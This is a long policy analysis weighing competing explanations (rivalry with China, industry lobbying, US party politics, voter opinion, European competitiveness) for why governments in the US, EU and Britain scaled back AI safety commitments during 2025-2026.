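Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the security argument persists because it is useful to companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In what he calls "mutually assured deregulation", each country then cuts its rules because the other might, and both end up less safe.

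His best evidence comes from March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, also citing national security. Anthropic, which usually supports regulation more than the other two, urged the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

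Transformer gives older examples. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, would "let China take the lead on AI".

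The companies clearly used fear of China to ask for things they wanted anyway. It is harder to show that officials didn't believe the companies, or that the requests changed what officials did, since Trump had already revoked Biden's order by March 2025. Most of Abiri's article is about whether deregulation makes a country safer, which is a different question. Even if it doesn't, officials can sincerely believe that it does and act on that belief. Abiri accepts that some policymakers genuinely seek security, and suggests that they see the contest as more zero-sum than it is.

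The critics are also less independent of each other than they appear, so their agreement does not amount to three separate findings. Abiri cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, as do Rendall and colleagues, and Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

Those who take the danger seriously can make a strong case that even a one-year lead in AI could matter a great deal if war might come soon, although such leads tend to fade. Michael Horowitz, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points to research showing that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips for its own AI. Many American commanders believe Xi wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, though nobody outside Beijing knows whether he intends to.

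Abiri also sets out an argument that is harder to answer, which he attributes partly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The argument is that safety discoveries spread to everyone, while a country that works on capability keeps more of the gain, so careful countries help their rivals and fall behind. Abiri replies that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology benefited the countries that followed them, but the comparison is loose. A more direct answer is that the argument applies to research, not to the duties Trump removed, since China learns nothing when OpenAI reports its test results to the Commerce Department.

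McGuire and Horowitz argue that China should be treated as a serious military rival and that chips should therefore be kept out of China. Neither asks for weaker safety testing. A reader could accept everything they say about the danger and still see no reason to repeal a reporting requirement.

### Selling chips to the rival

A government that gave up safety rules to stay ahead of China should be reluctant to sell China technology that would help it catch up. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the American government. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider export licences for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

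Trump promised that the sales would protect national security, create jobs and "keep America's lead in AI" (The Express Tribune, 2025). He did not let Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips in China. Officials called this a compromise because they feared that a total ban would help the Chinese company Huawei build up its chip business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the same argument. Some members of Trump's cabinet wanted to get China "addicted" to American technology (Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*).

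According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), the president had concluded that the security risk was fairly low because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. McGuire disagreed, writing that the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American chip then available in China, and better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. Both performance claims could be true, because a system can combine many weaker chips. But McGuire added that Huawei couldn't make enough of them, and estimated that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in the following year.

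Some administration officials define winning the race differently. Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI was close, as Transformer reports. If winning means selling the most chips and software, selling to China helps the US win, and does not show that the administration never believed in the race.

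That defence of the sales weakens the case against safety rules, because it is strongest if AI is a long contest for customers in which no single month matters much. The case for dropping the rules depends most on AI being a short race to a decisive advantage, in which losing a month could mean losing the race. An official can sincerely hold either view, but it is hard to believe both fully.

The sales also count against state rivalry as the main driver. If fear of China had been decisive, officials should have cut the rules that slowed American developers but kept the export controls. Trump loosened both. In May 2025 his Commerce Department had already announced that it would rescind Biden's limits on chip exports to other countries. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that the department complained of the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy but didn't discuss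 which dangerous uses the limits were meant to stop. They see a shift from preventing threats to helping American industry, which is closer to the market competition explanation. The H200 decision also followed a meeting between Trump and Xi, so better relations with Beijing may have been part of the motive.

The test is limited because Trump approved the H200 sales almost eleven months after he revoked Biden's order, and the administration could have changed its mind in that time. Its members also disagreed with each other, and Bloomberg Government's source mentioned a proposal to export no AI chips to China at all.

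### Biden wanted to beat China too

The Biden administration was at least as worried about China. It restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, a year before Biden signed his AI order. In January 2025 it proposed export limits on model weights as well as chips. Reporters at Axios wrote that month that every background conversation with senior Biden officials "came back to China". In his farewell address, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI, and warned that without safeguards AI could create new threats.

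Belief in a race is not enough to make a government retreat from its safety commitments. According to Transformer, important Biden officials thought that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it could gain lasting dominance. This is a stronger version of the race argument than the one Sacks and Krishnan put forward, yet the officials who held it added safety duties. They seem to have reasoned that a technology powerful enough to decide the race also needed watching.

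Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, combined the two ideas in June 2023, when he launched his own framework for AI policy and warned that China's Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules for AI. Elizabeth Warren did much the same at the Senate hearing in December 2026, calling for limits on AI development and for keeping American technology away from China's military.

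Trump was already promising to cancel Biden's order when the Stanford figures still showed a clear American lead. He may have feared losing that lead later, but he wasn't reacting to a loss that had already happened. This timing doesn't fit well with the argument that the rivalry was milder under Biden and that only the closer race of 2025 forced the government to drop the rules.

Rivalry better explains why American commitments were light in the first place. Abiri describes an American consensus that any regulation must leave the country able to outcompete China, and says that Washington rejected strict international caps because authoritarian competitors would ignore them. Beijing opposes any framework that might contain its progress. Abiri sees the weakness of the Bletchley Declaration as one result. Fear of the other side was already limiting safety commitments in 2023, when governments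 were making the most ambitious ones.

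## American party politics as the explanation

The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted the United States to beat China, and mostly the same companies built frontier models under both, but the party in the White House changed in January 2025. People who blame "politics" for the retreat may be making any of three claims, each of which leads to different expectations.

The simplest partisan explanation is that Republicans undid Biden's AI policy because it was Biden's. If so, they would have left alone any rules he had nothing to do with. Another is that Trump's coalition included technology investors who opposed regulation in general. In that case, the coalition would have opposed any costly rule, even one from a Republican state. The last is that many Republicans had come to see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing rules on speech. They would then have cut work on bias and misinformation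 but kept the tests for weapons risks.

### Undoing Biden's work

Trump had promised for more than a year to repeal Biden's AI order before he revoked it along with 77 other Biden actions. In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, he still described Biden's order as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

Leicht's essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit, explains how this kind of loyalty works day to day. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI, and they welcomed experts who could explain it. By 2025 they thought they understood it, and safety had a reputation as Biden-era regulation. A Republican who heard a good argument for testing would first ask whether Democrats had wanted it a year earlier. Experts had reputations too, since an aide could find out in one search which side they had taken on California's SB 1047.

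Party politics explains the repeal of Biden's order well, even if no one in the new administration had studied what the order did. It explains the administration's later actions less well. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) lists several of these, including an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and the December order, which seeks a "minimally burdensome" national framework. By then the administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI, though Biden hadn't written the state laws and Republican legislatures had passed some of them.

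### Technology investors in the coalition

Investors in Trump's coalition better explain the campaign against state laws. David Sacks was a venture capitalist. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Sacks, his White House colleague Michael Kratsios and the Republican Party's allies in Silicon Valley all supported a pause on state AI laws. The pause was also the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

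This claim is hard to separate from the market competition explanation because investors and companies wanted the same thing. Companies lobby whichever party governs, while investors who join a coalition gain influence when their side wins and gives them jobs. If the investors were decisive, the policy should weaken when they leave office or fall out with the president, even if companies lobby as hard as before.

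The timing limits how much investors' influence can explain. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, about seven months after he first promised to cancel Biden's order, so their endorsement can't have won that promise. Investors may still have helped decide what replaced the order. There is good evidence that people with money in AI held important posts and wanted light regulation, but it is much less clear whether a Republican White House without them would have acted differently.

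### What "safety" meant to Republicans

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025, associated AI safety with censorship. In December 2024 he asked the Justice Department about foreign influence on American AI policy. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), one of his complaints was an agreement with Britain to align how the two countries evaluated AI models. Cruz saw this agreement on testing as a way for foreign speech rules to reach the United States. He connected such cooperation to European governments that punished American companies for not censoring alleged misinformation, and said Biden had already imposed "censorship-enabling restrictions".

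In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had helped shape an AI bill in Texas. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes the bill's "so-called 'safety' standards" as aligned with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". In his letter to the group (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), Cruz complained that it wanted laws against AI bias "with the goal of preventing 'catastrophic events'". Safety researchers usually reserve phrases like this for disasters such as an engineered epidemic.

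Like Cruz, the conservative group MRC Free Speech America criticized Biden's AI order. It counted the order among 57 "censorship initiatives" of his administration and argued against it in *Initiative #7* (2025).

These critics had a point about the documents' scope. Biden's order covered equity and civil rights as well as biological weapons. Kraus notes that misinformation, diversity and climate change appear in the G7's 2023 code of conduct alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. In the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration recommended removing those three subjects from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the Commerce Department. It also criticised international codes of conduct "that promote cultural agendas". The same month, Trump signed an order against "woke AI", setting conditions for the models federal agencies buy.

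Much of what the government cut and kept in 2025 fits this reading of "safety". It cut the American institute's work on bias but kept its tests for cyberattacks and weapons. MRC Free Speech America noted that the administration had rebranded the institute "instead of dismantling" it.

Two decisions don't fit this explanation. Howard Lutnick also left out loss of control over AI, a danger unrelated to race or gender. And Biden's requirement that companies disclose tests of whether their AI could help with weapons was dropped, though few Republicans could have mistaken it for censorship. It was dropped because it was in the same document as the rules on equity, but Trump could have reissued it separately at any time and didn't. Dislike of regulation or indifference to the danger must also be part of the explanation.

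### Did voters want the change?

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a survey experiment to test what people want from AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They recruited people through online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

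Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. Three pairs were about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- the aim was either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation;
- the authors were either governments or technology firms;
- the rules were either national or international.

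In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary at random, so researchers can measure each one's separate effect on people's choices.

A proposal's aim mattered most. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety instead of innovation, while the other two features made a difference of only about three points each. The 12-point figure somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time, leaving no choice between safety and innovation. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming majority.

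Americans had one of the stronger preferences for safety, along with the British and the Germans. They also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms, which is roughly the reverse of federal policy in 2025. On average, Americans rated their agreement that AI requires regulation at 5.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to favour government regulation more than people on the right, but ideology made no difference. Support depended on whether people saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. This doesn't quite show that Republicans and Democrats agree, because the researchers combined all seven countries and measured ideology with three economic questions, on matters such as income equality and public ownership. Those questions might not capture a Republican's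 worries about censorship.

More recent evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. In a Reuters poll published in October 2026, most voters wanted new federal rules and thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

None of these results shows what voters thought in November 2024. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't offer an option with fewer rules, ask whether people would accept losing to China in exchange for safety, or ask about testing frontier models. About 44% of American respondents failed a demanding attention check, although preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. Still, there is little sign that voters wanted the government to do less.

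### How a majority can lose

Politicians respond to the issues that decide votes, and a large majority may favour something without basing their votes on it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, 700 want safety rules and 300 don't. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents, some of whom work for AI companies or invest in them, would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backs the rules gains 7 votes and loses 15. Real politicians face the same problem, and campaign money makes it worse.

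Leicht thought AI safety had weak political support in early 2025. People told pollsters they supported safety rules, but safety was not among their priorities. Opponents could appeal to things voters did care about, such as economic growth, less bureaucracy and American supremacy. Safety was associated with Democrats closely enough to provoke Republican retaliation, but no prominent Democrat had campaigned on it, and few objected when Vance dismissed it in Paris.

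Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest a further reason. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job preferred safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents. Officials and their advisers mostly come from that group, so the people they talk to may give them a misleading picture of public opinion. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

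If few people choose a candidate based on AI policy, the 2024 election could change that policy without voters having chosen the change. They elected Trump mostly for other reasons and got his party's AI policy as a result.

### The attempt to block state laws

The fight over preemption shows how divided Republicans were about AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the June version from Cruz's Senate committee linked the ban to $500 million of new broadband funding. Nearly 100 state AI laws were already in force, and almost 1,000 more were under consideration.

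Opposition to the ban came from both parties. Inside Privacy counts legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. There were 27 Republican governors at the time, so most of them opposed a measure that the White House's technology advisers supported. Republican dissenters in the Senate argued that the ban would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and violate states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the entire budget bill in the House if the ban stayed in.

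Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried that the ban would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. She agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

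The ban was less unpopular than the margin suggests. After the compromise failed, senators who had supported the ban had little to gain by defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the defeat shows that the investors' influence in the White House did not extend to the whole party.

The administration then tried to get much the same result without Congress. In the Action Plan, three weeks after the vote, officials suggested withholding federal money from states with "burdensome" AI laws, a proposal that Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* criticized. In December, Trump turned the suggestion into an executive order. Such an order can't cancel a state law, so he relied on pressure. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* explains that he told officials to identify state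 laws that mandate ideological bias or alter truthful answers, and to restrict broadband funding for states that didn't comply with his national framework. The Senate had rejected the use of broadband money for this purpose in July. The concern about ideological bias came from the Republican quarrel with "safety", so the order served both the investors and the party's critics of censorship.

Only Congress could settle the matter, and the proposals before it changed in 2026. In March, the White House sent Congress a framework with seven priorities, including protecting children. A draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act included liability for harm, a framework for evaluating models, and rules to protect young people. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the draft was unlikely to advance as written, but parts of it had support from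 both parties.

In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act, which combined a three-year block on state laws with new federal duties for frontier developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have to be open about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the bill would protect whistleblowers and create a role for independent organisations that verify safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

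Obernolte now accepted federal duties, although, as LawAI points out, he had supported the 2025 ban, which would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". His party and the president were the same as before, so party politics can't explain the change. LawAI opposed the new draft too, but argued that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

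Cruz, who had put the word "safety" in quotation marks in early 2025, also changed his position. He told two conferences that the country had to both speed up AI development and manage its risks, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* took its title from his answer. Common Dreams reported that his AI framework still had separate sections on fighting government censorship and countering "burdensome" state and foreign rules. But by September 2026 he was negotiating an AI safety bill with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes the talks largely to an Anthropic researcher's resignation, at a time of growing concern that developers were losing control of frontier models.

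Republican Josh Hawley pressed for a vote on a bill he had written with Democrat Richard Blumenthal (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, also a Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" for AI, controlled by the companies rather than the government. He thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the midterm elections and unlikely soon after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By the November elections, Congress had passed neither a national safety law nor a general block on state ones.

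### States under the same pressures

The states are close to a natural experiment because they all face the same rivalry with China, and mostly the same companies sell AI in all of them. If either pressure alone decided policy, the states should have made similar choices, whereas if party alone decided it, their choices should have followed party lines.

| State | Governor's party in 2025 | What happened |
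|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Governor vetoed safety duties for frontier models in 2024 and signed a disclosure law in 2025 |
| New York | Democratic | Passed the RAISE Act on frontier models |
| Illinois | Democratic | Legislature passed a frontier model bill in 2026 |
| Colorado | Democratic | Passed a major AI law in 2024, but its governor later backed a federal moratorium on state laws |
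| Texas | Republican | Passed the Responsible AI Governance Act in 2025, after dropping stricter parts |
| Utah | Republican | Passed rules for mental health chatbots |
| Florida | Republican | Governor proposed an AI bill of rights in December 2025 |

Party is a poor guide to whether a state regulates AI at all. Texas has a Republican legislature, yet the first draft of its Responsible AI Governance Act would have required approval tests before anyone could use an AI system. Cruz compared the draft to European law. When he tried to block state rules, Governor Greg Abbott stayed quiet, but Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, objected that this would prevent "common-sense protections" for children, according to the Houston Chronicle (2025). In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis also opposed federal preemption, and he announced his own proposals a week before Trump signed the December order.

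Democrats were not united either. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the country's most important AI laws in 2024, but Kraus reports that by August 2025 Polis supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. This put him on Sacks's side on preemption, which most Republican governors opposed.

Party does seem to predict what kind of law a state passes. The frontier model laws that Obernolte and Trahan wanted to make federal came from California, New York and Illinois, all with Democratic governors. The Republican states in the table mostly dealt with harms that people already see, such as chatbots posing as therapists. Seven states are too few to prove a pattern, and California has the advantage of being home to most of the companies. But the difference suggests that Republicans who support AI regulation don't necessarily support safety commitments on frontier models.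 Someone who opposed the federal ban to protect children or states' rights might have no opinion about testing models for biological weapons risks.

Party control predicts the federal change of January 2025 very well, but it predicts the positions of individual politicians badly. In 2025, party alone wasn't enough to predict whether a Republican agreed with Cruz or with Blackburn. A year later, Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers of both parties "all over the map". A small group with a shared outlook could act alone in the White House, but people with the same outlook in Congress and the states had to persuade Republicans who cared more about children, jobs or local control.

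### What the 2026 elections have changed

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate halt to new data centres, defeated Abbott for the governorship.

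AI probably didn't decide the midterms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it swayed votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton, who cited high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as well as discontent with Trump's support for the AI industry. Voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres. These votes were about electricity bills, water and land, and many of these voters may never have heard of a frontier model.

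The data centres did, however, give people a reason to vote on AI, which safety had not. Leicht's 2025 prediction that Democrats were unlikely to make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028 has proved wrong. In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, named AI safety as one of three priorities for the party, alongside affordability and accountability. He asked for independent evaluation of models, measures against cyber and biological risks, and a special Senate committee on AI. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems on their own. The same letter discussed energy bills and farmers' water, combining popular complaints with experts' concerns about safety.

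*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026) reported that Van Hollen, one of the candidates, replied with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee. His rival, Chuck Schumer, listed protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres among his priorities. In the House, Trahan plans to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards.

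None of this has changed the law yet, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. But technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development, according to AsiaOne. Democrats will soon be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy expects this to bring much closer oversight.

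Passing a law is harder. On the early counts, the Democrats could have as many as 56 of 100 senators and 261 of 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and three days after the election he promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" from AI.

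Hashim expects a strong bill to pass in early 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who led the party to defeat. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, also thinks a law is more likely than most people think. He points out that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

If the Democrats pass mandatory testing and Trump vetoes it with nearly all Republicans supporting him, party politics will look like the main obstacle in Washington. If a dozen Republican senators vote to override him, or if he signs, party politics will look like a much weaker explanation. If Democrats, once in power, concentrate on data centres and electricity prices and leave frontier models alone, that would suggest the issue still doesn't win enough votes for either party to spend much effort on it.

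## Why governments outside the United States changed course

The American election can't by itself explain why governments elsewhere weakened their safety commitments. France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models a year before Trump won. In Britain, Labour came to power in July 2024 promising to legislate on frontier AI, then shelved the plan. If Trump's victory changed British or EU policy, it did so through some link to the United States, such as trade, and that link needs separate evidence.

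### Four ways the same change can appear in many countries

Governments may change course at around the same time because they face the same economic pressure. If ministers everywhere see AI companies earning billions and fear that their own country will miss out, they may all loosen their rules without consulting each other. If this explanation is right, the pressure should affect even countries that depend little on the United States, and their cabinet papers should cover growth and investment and contain little about what other governments want.

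Imitation means that one government copies another because the other's policy looks successful or respectable. Safety institutes probably spread this way, since Britain and the United States set theirs up in November 2023 and Japan, Canada and South Korea followed. An imitator acts later than the government it copies and often borrows its wording. Officials usually name that government, because they have no reason to hide the imitation.

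In coercion, a stronger country threatens others with tariffs, or with the loss of military protection or technology, unless they change their rules. If coercion explains a change, the record should contain a demand followed by a matching concession. The most exposed countries should concede first, and on the rules the stronger country dislikes most. Coercion is hard to document because ministers rarely admit to giving in, and a government may drop a plan before anyone makes a threat.

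The last possibility is that each government changed course for its own domestic reasons, such as a prime minister resigning, a parliament running out of time or a party splitting. If so, the decisions should be scattered over time, and each should make sense to someone who follows only that country's politics.

The number of countries that weakened their commitments doesn't show whether governments copied each other or acted separately. If they copied each other, ten retreats are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, which statisticians call Galton's problem. Separate decisions can also look like a connected trend when they are listed together. Suppose each of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration had a 30% chance of weakening some AI commitment in 2025, independently of the others. About eight would do so, and a writer collecting examples could find all eight.

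### The Paris summit

Kraus points out that France was planning its AI Action Summit well before Trump's election. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the new name reflected President Emmanuel Macron's wish to talk about adopting AI and investing in it. Britain had capped its 2023 summit at 100 people from about 30 countries. France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder but helped attract money.

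Macron secured promises of €109 billion in investment over the next few years. In his speech on 10 February 2025, he recommended French nuclear power for data centres, joking about Trump's slogan on oil drilling: "here we just 'plug baby, plug!'" He described a European model for AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. CSIS notes that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

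JD Vance spoke the next day, in his first foreign address as vice president. His main points were that American AI should remain the world's standard, AI should be free of "ideological bias", workers should benefit from it, and heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Kraus quotes him dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" and warning that restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The European laws he attacked by name were mainly the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the EU's privacy law.

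Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke immediately after Vance. She was also optimistic, and said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". She announced that the EU would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged for European AI. Vance's speech can't have caused her optimistic tone, since she had no time to rewrite her speech, although her staff may have guessed what he would say.

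CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, that signed the final declaration, while The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* gives 58 countries. The signatories wanted to spread access to AI, limit its energy use and study its effects on jobs. CSIS found that safety had seemingly disappeared from the official documents, which is almost right. The text that the Prime Minister of Canada published does mention "questions of safety", but in a long list of subjects for "global reflection" that also includes linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

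The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, for different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The Standard quoted the spokesperson as saying that it also didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The British government also cited the "national interest", according to The Brussels Times, but that term is too broad to identify a specific objection.

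The French hosts had mostly replaced the safety agenda before Vance spoke at the Paris summit, although many people remember him as the one who ended it. France's own wish for investment explains its choices better than a wish to win an American signature. The hosts had three months between the American election and the summit, so they could have cut safety from the drafts to get the United States to sign. But they would then surely have cut the passages on diversity and the environment too, which the Trump administration disliked much more. They kept those passages, and the United States did not sign.

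Safety researchers held side events at the Paris summit, some of them on the loss of human control. Several groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit were very disappointed with Paris, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

### The European Union

European leaders were worried about their economies before Trump returned to office. In September 2024, two months before the American election, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and that dense, overlapping rules, including those on AI, were holding back its young companies. Commission officials often cited his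 report when they later proposed to simplify EU law.

The AI liability directive was one of the first measures the Commission dropped. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, by giving them access to evidence and sometimes letting courts presume that the system had caused the damage. Henna Virkkunen denied that the Commission dropped it to please Vance, and two facts support her. The withdrawal appeared in the Commission's programme for the year, which takes much longer than a few days to prepare, and the Commission's stated reason was that member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree. Kraus notes that France had been questioning the directive well before Trump's election.

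In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, lending and medical devices. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, some could start as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products as late as August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states backed both dates in their negotiating positions. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. That was true, but the delay also suited those who wanted lighter rules.

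The United States applied pressure throughout. In February 2025 Trump signed an order describing how he would use tariffs against foreign measures that discriminated against American companies, and his administration later lobbied against parts of the AI Act, according to Kraus. In September 2026 a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), described continuing pressure on the EU, through tariffs and other means, to ease digital rules that the biggest American technology companies opposed.

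The EU loosened its rules on high-risk uses, which apply to anyone who builds or uses such systems, including European banks, employers and manufacturers. It kept its rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which apply mostly to a few American companies. The rules for these models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies began on schedule a year later. If Washington's threats had driven the retreat, the EU should have loosened these rules first.

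This is evidence against American pressure being the main cause of the change in Brussels, but it is weaker than it first appears. American companies also sell high-risk systems and gain from the delay. Weakening the rules for general-purpose models would also have needed a vote in Parliament. A Commission that feared tariffs could keep its powers and use them leniently. Still, the pattern fits Draghi's worries about European business better than it fits a demand from Washington.

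### Britain

Britain moved in the opposite direction from the one party politics would predict. The Conservatives had declined to legislate on frontier AI, while Labour had promised a bill on frontier models. Within weeks of taking office, Labour ministers commissioned a plan for using AI to speed up economic growth. They published this AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, when the bill was already late.

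There is some evidence that Trump then prolonged the delay. In February 2025 Labour sources told reporters that ministers were holding the bill back partly to stay in line with his administration. Britain wanted a trade deal with the United States, and the two governments announced one in May. Nobody has produced evidence that the United States demanded that Britain drop the bill. But a government hoping for a deal might have delayed the bill without being asked, and the anonymous sources had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing story.

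By late 2026 British ministers were struggling to agree on how far their AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. In October they added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before Parliament. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the bill with that clause, companies will no longer be able to refuse the British institute access.

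A dedicated AI law is further off. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that nations had to "draw a line in the sand" so that humans always keep control of AI (the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026)). Byrne (2026), one of the MPs, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, and Burnham called it the start of "a new conversation about AI". But two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would first seek common international safeguards, which they hope to pursue through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

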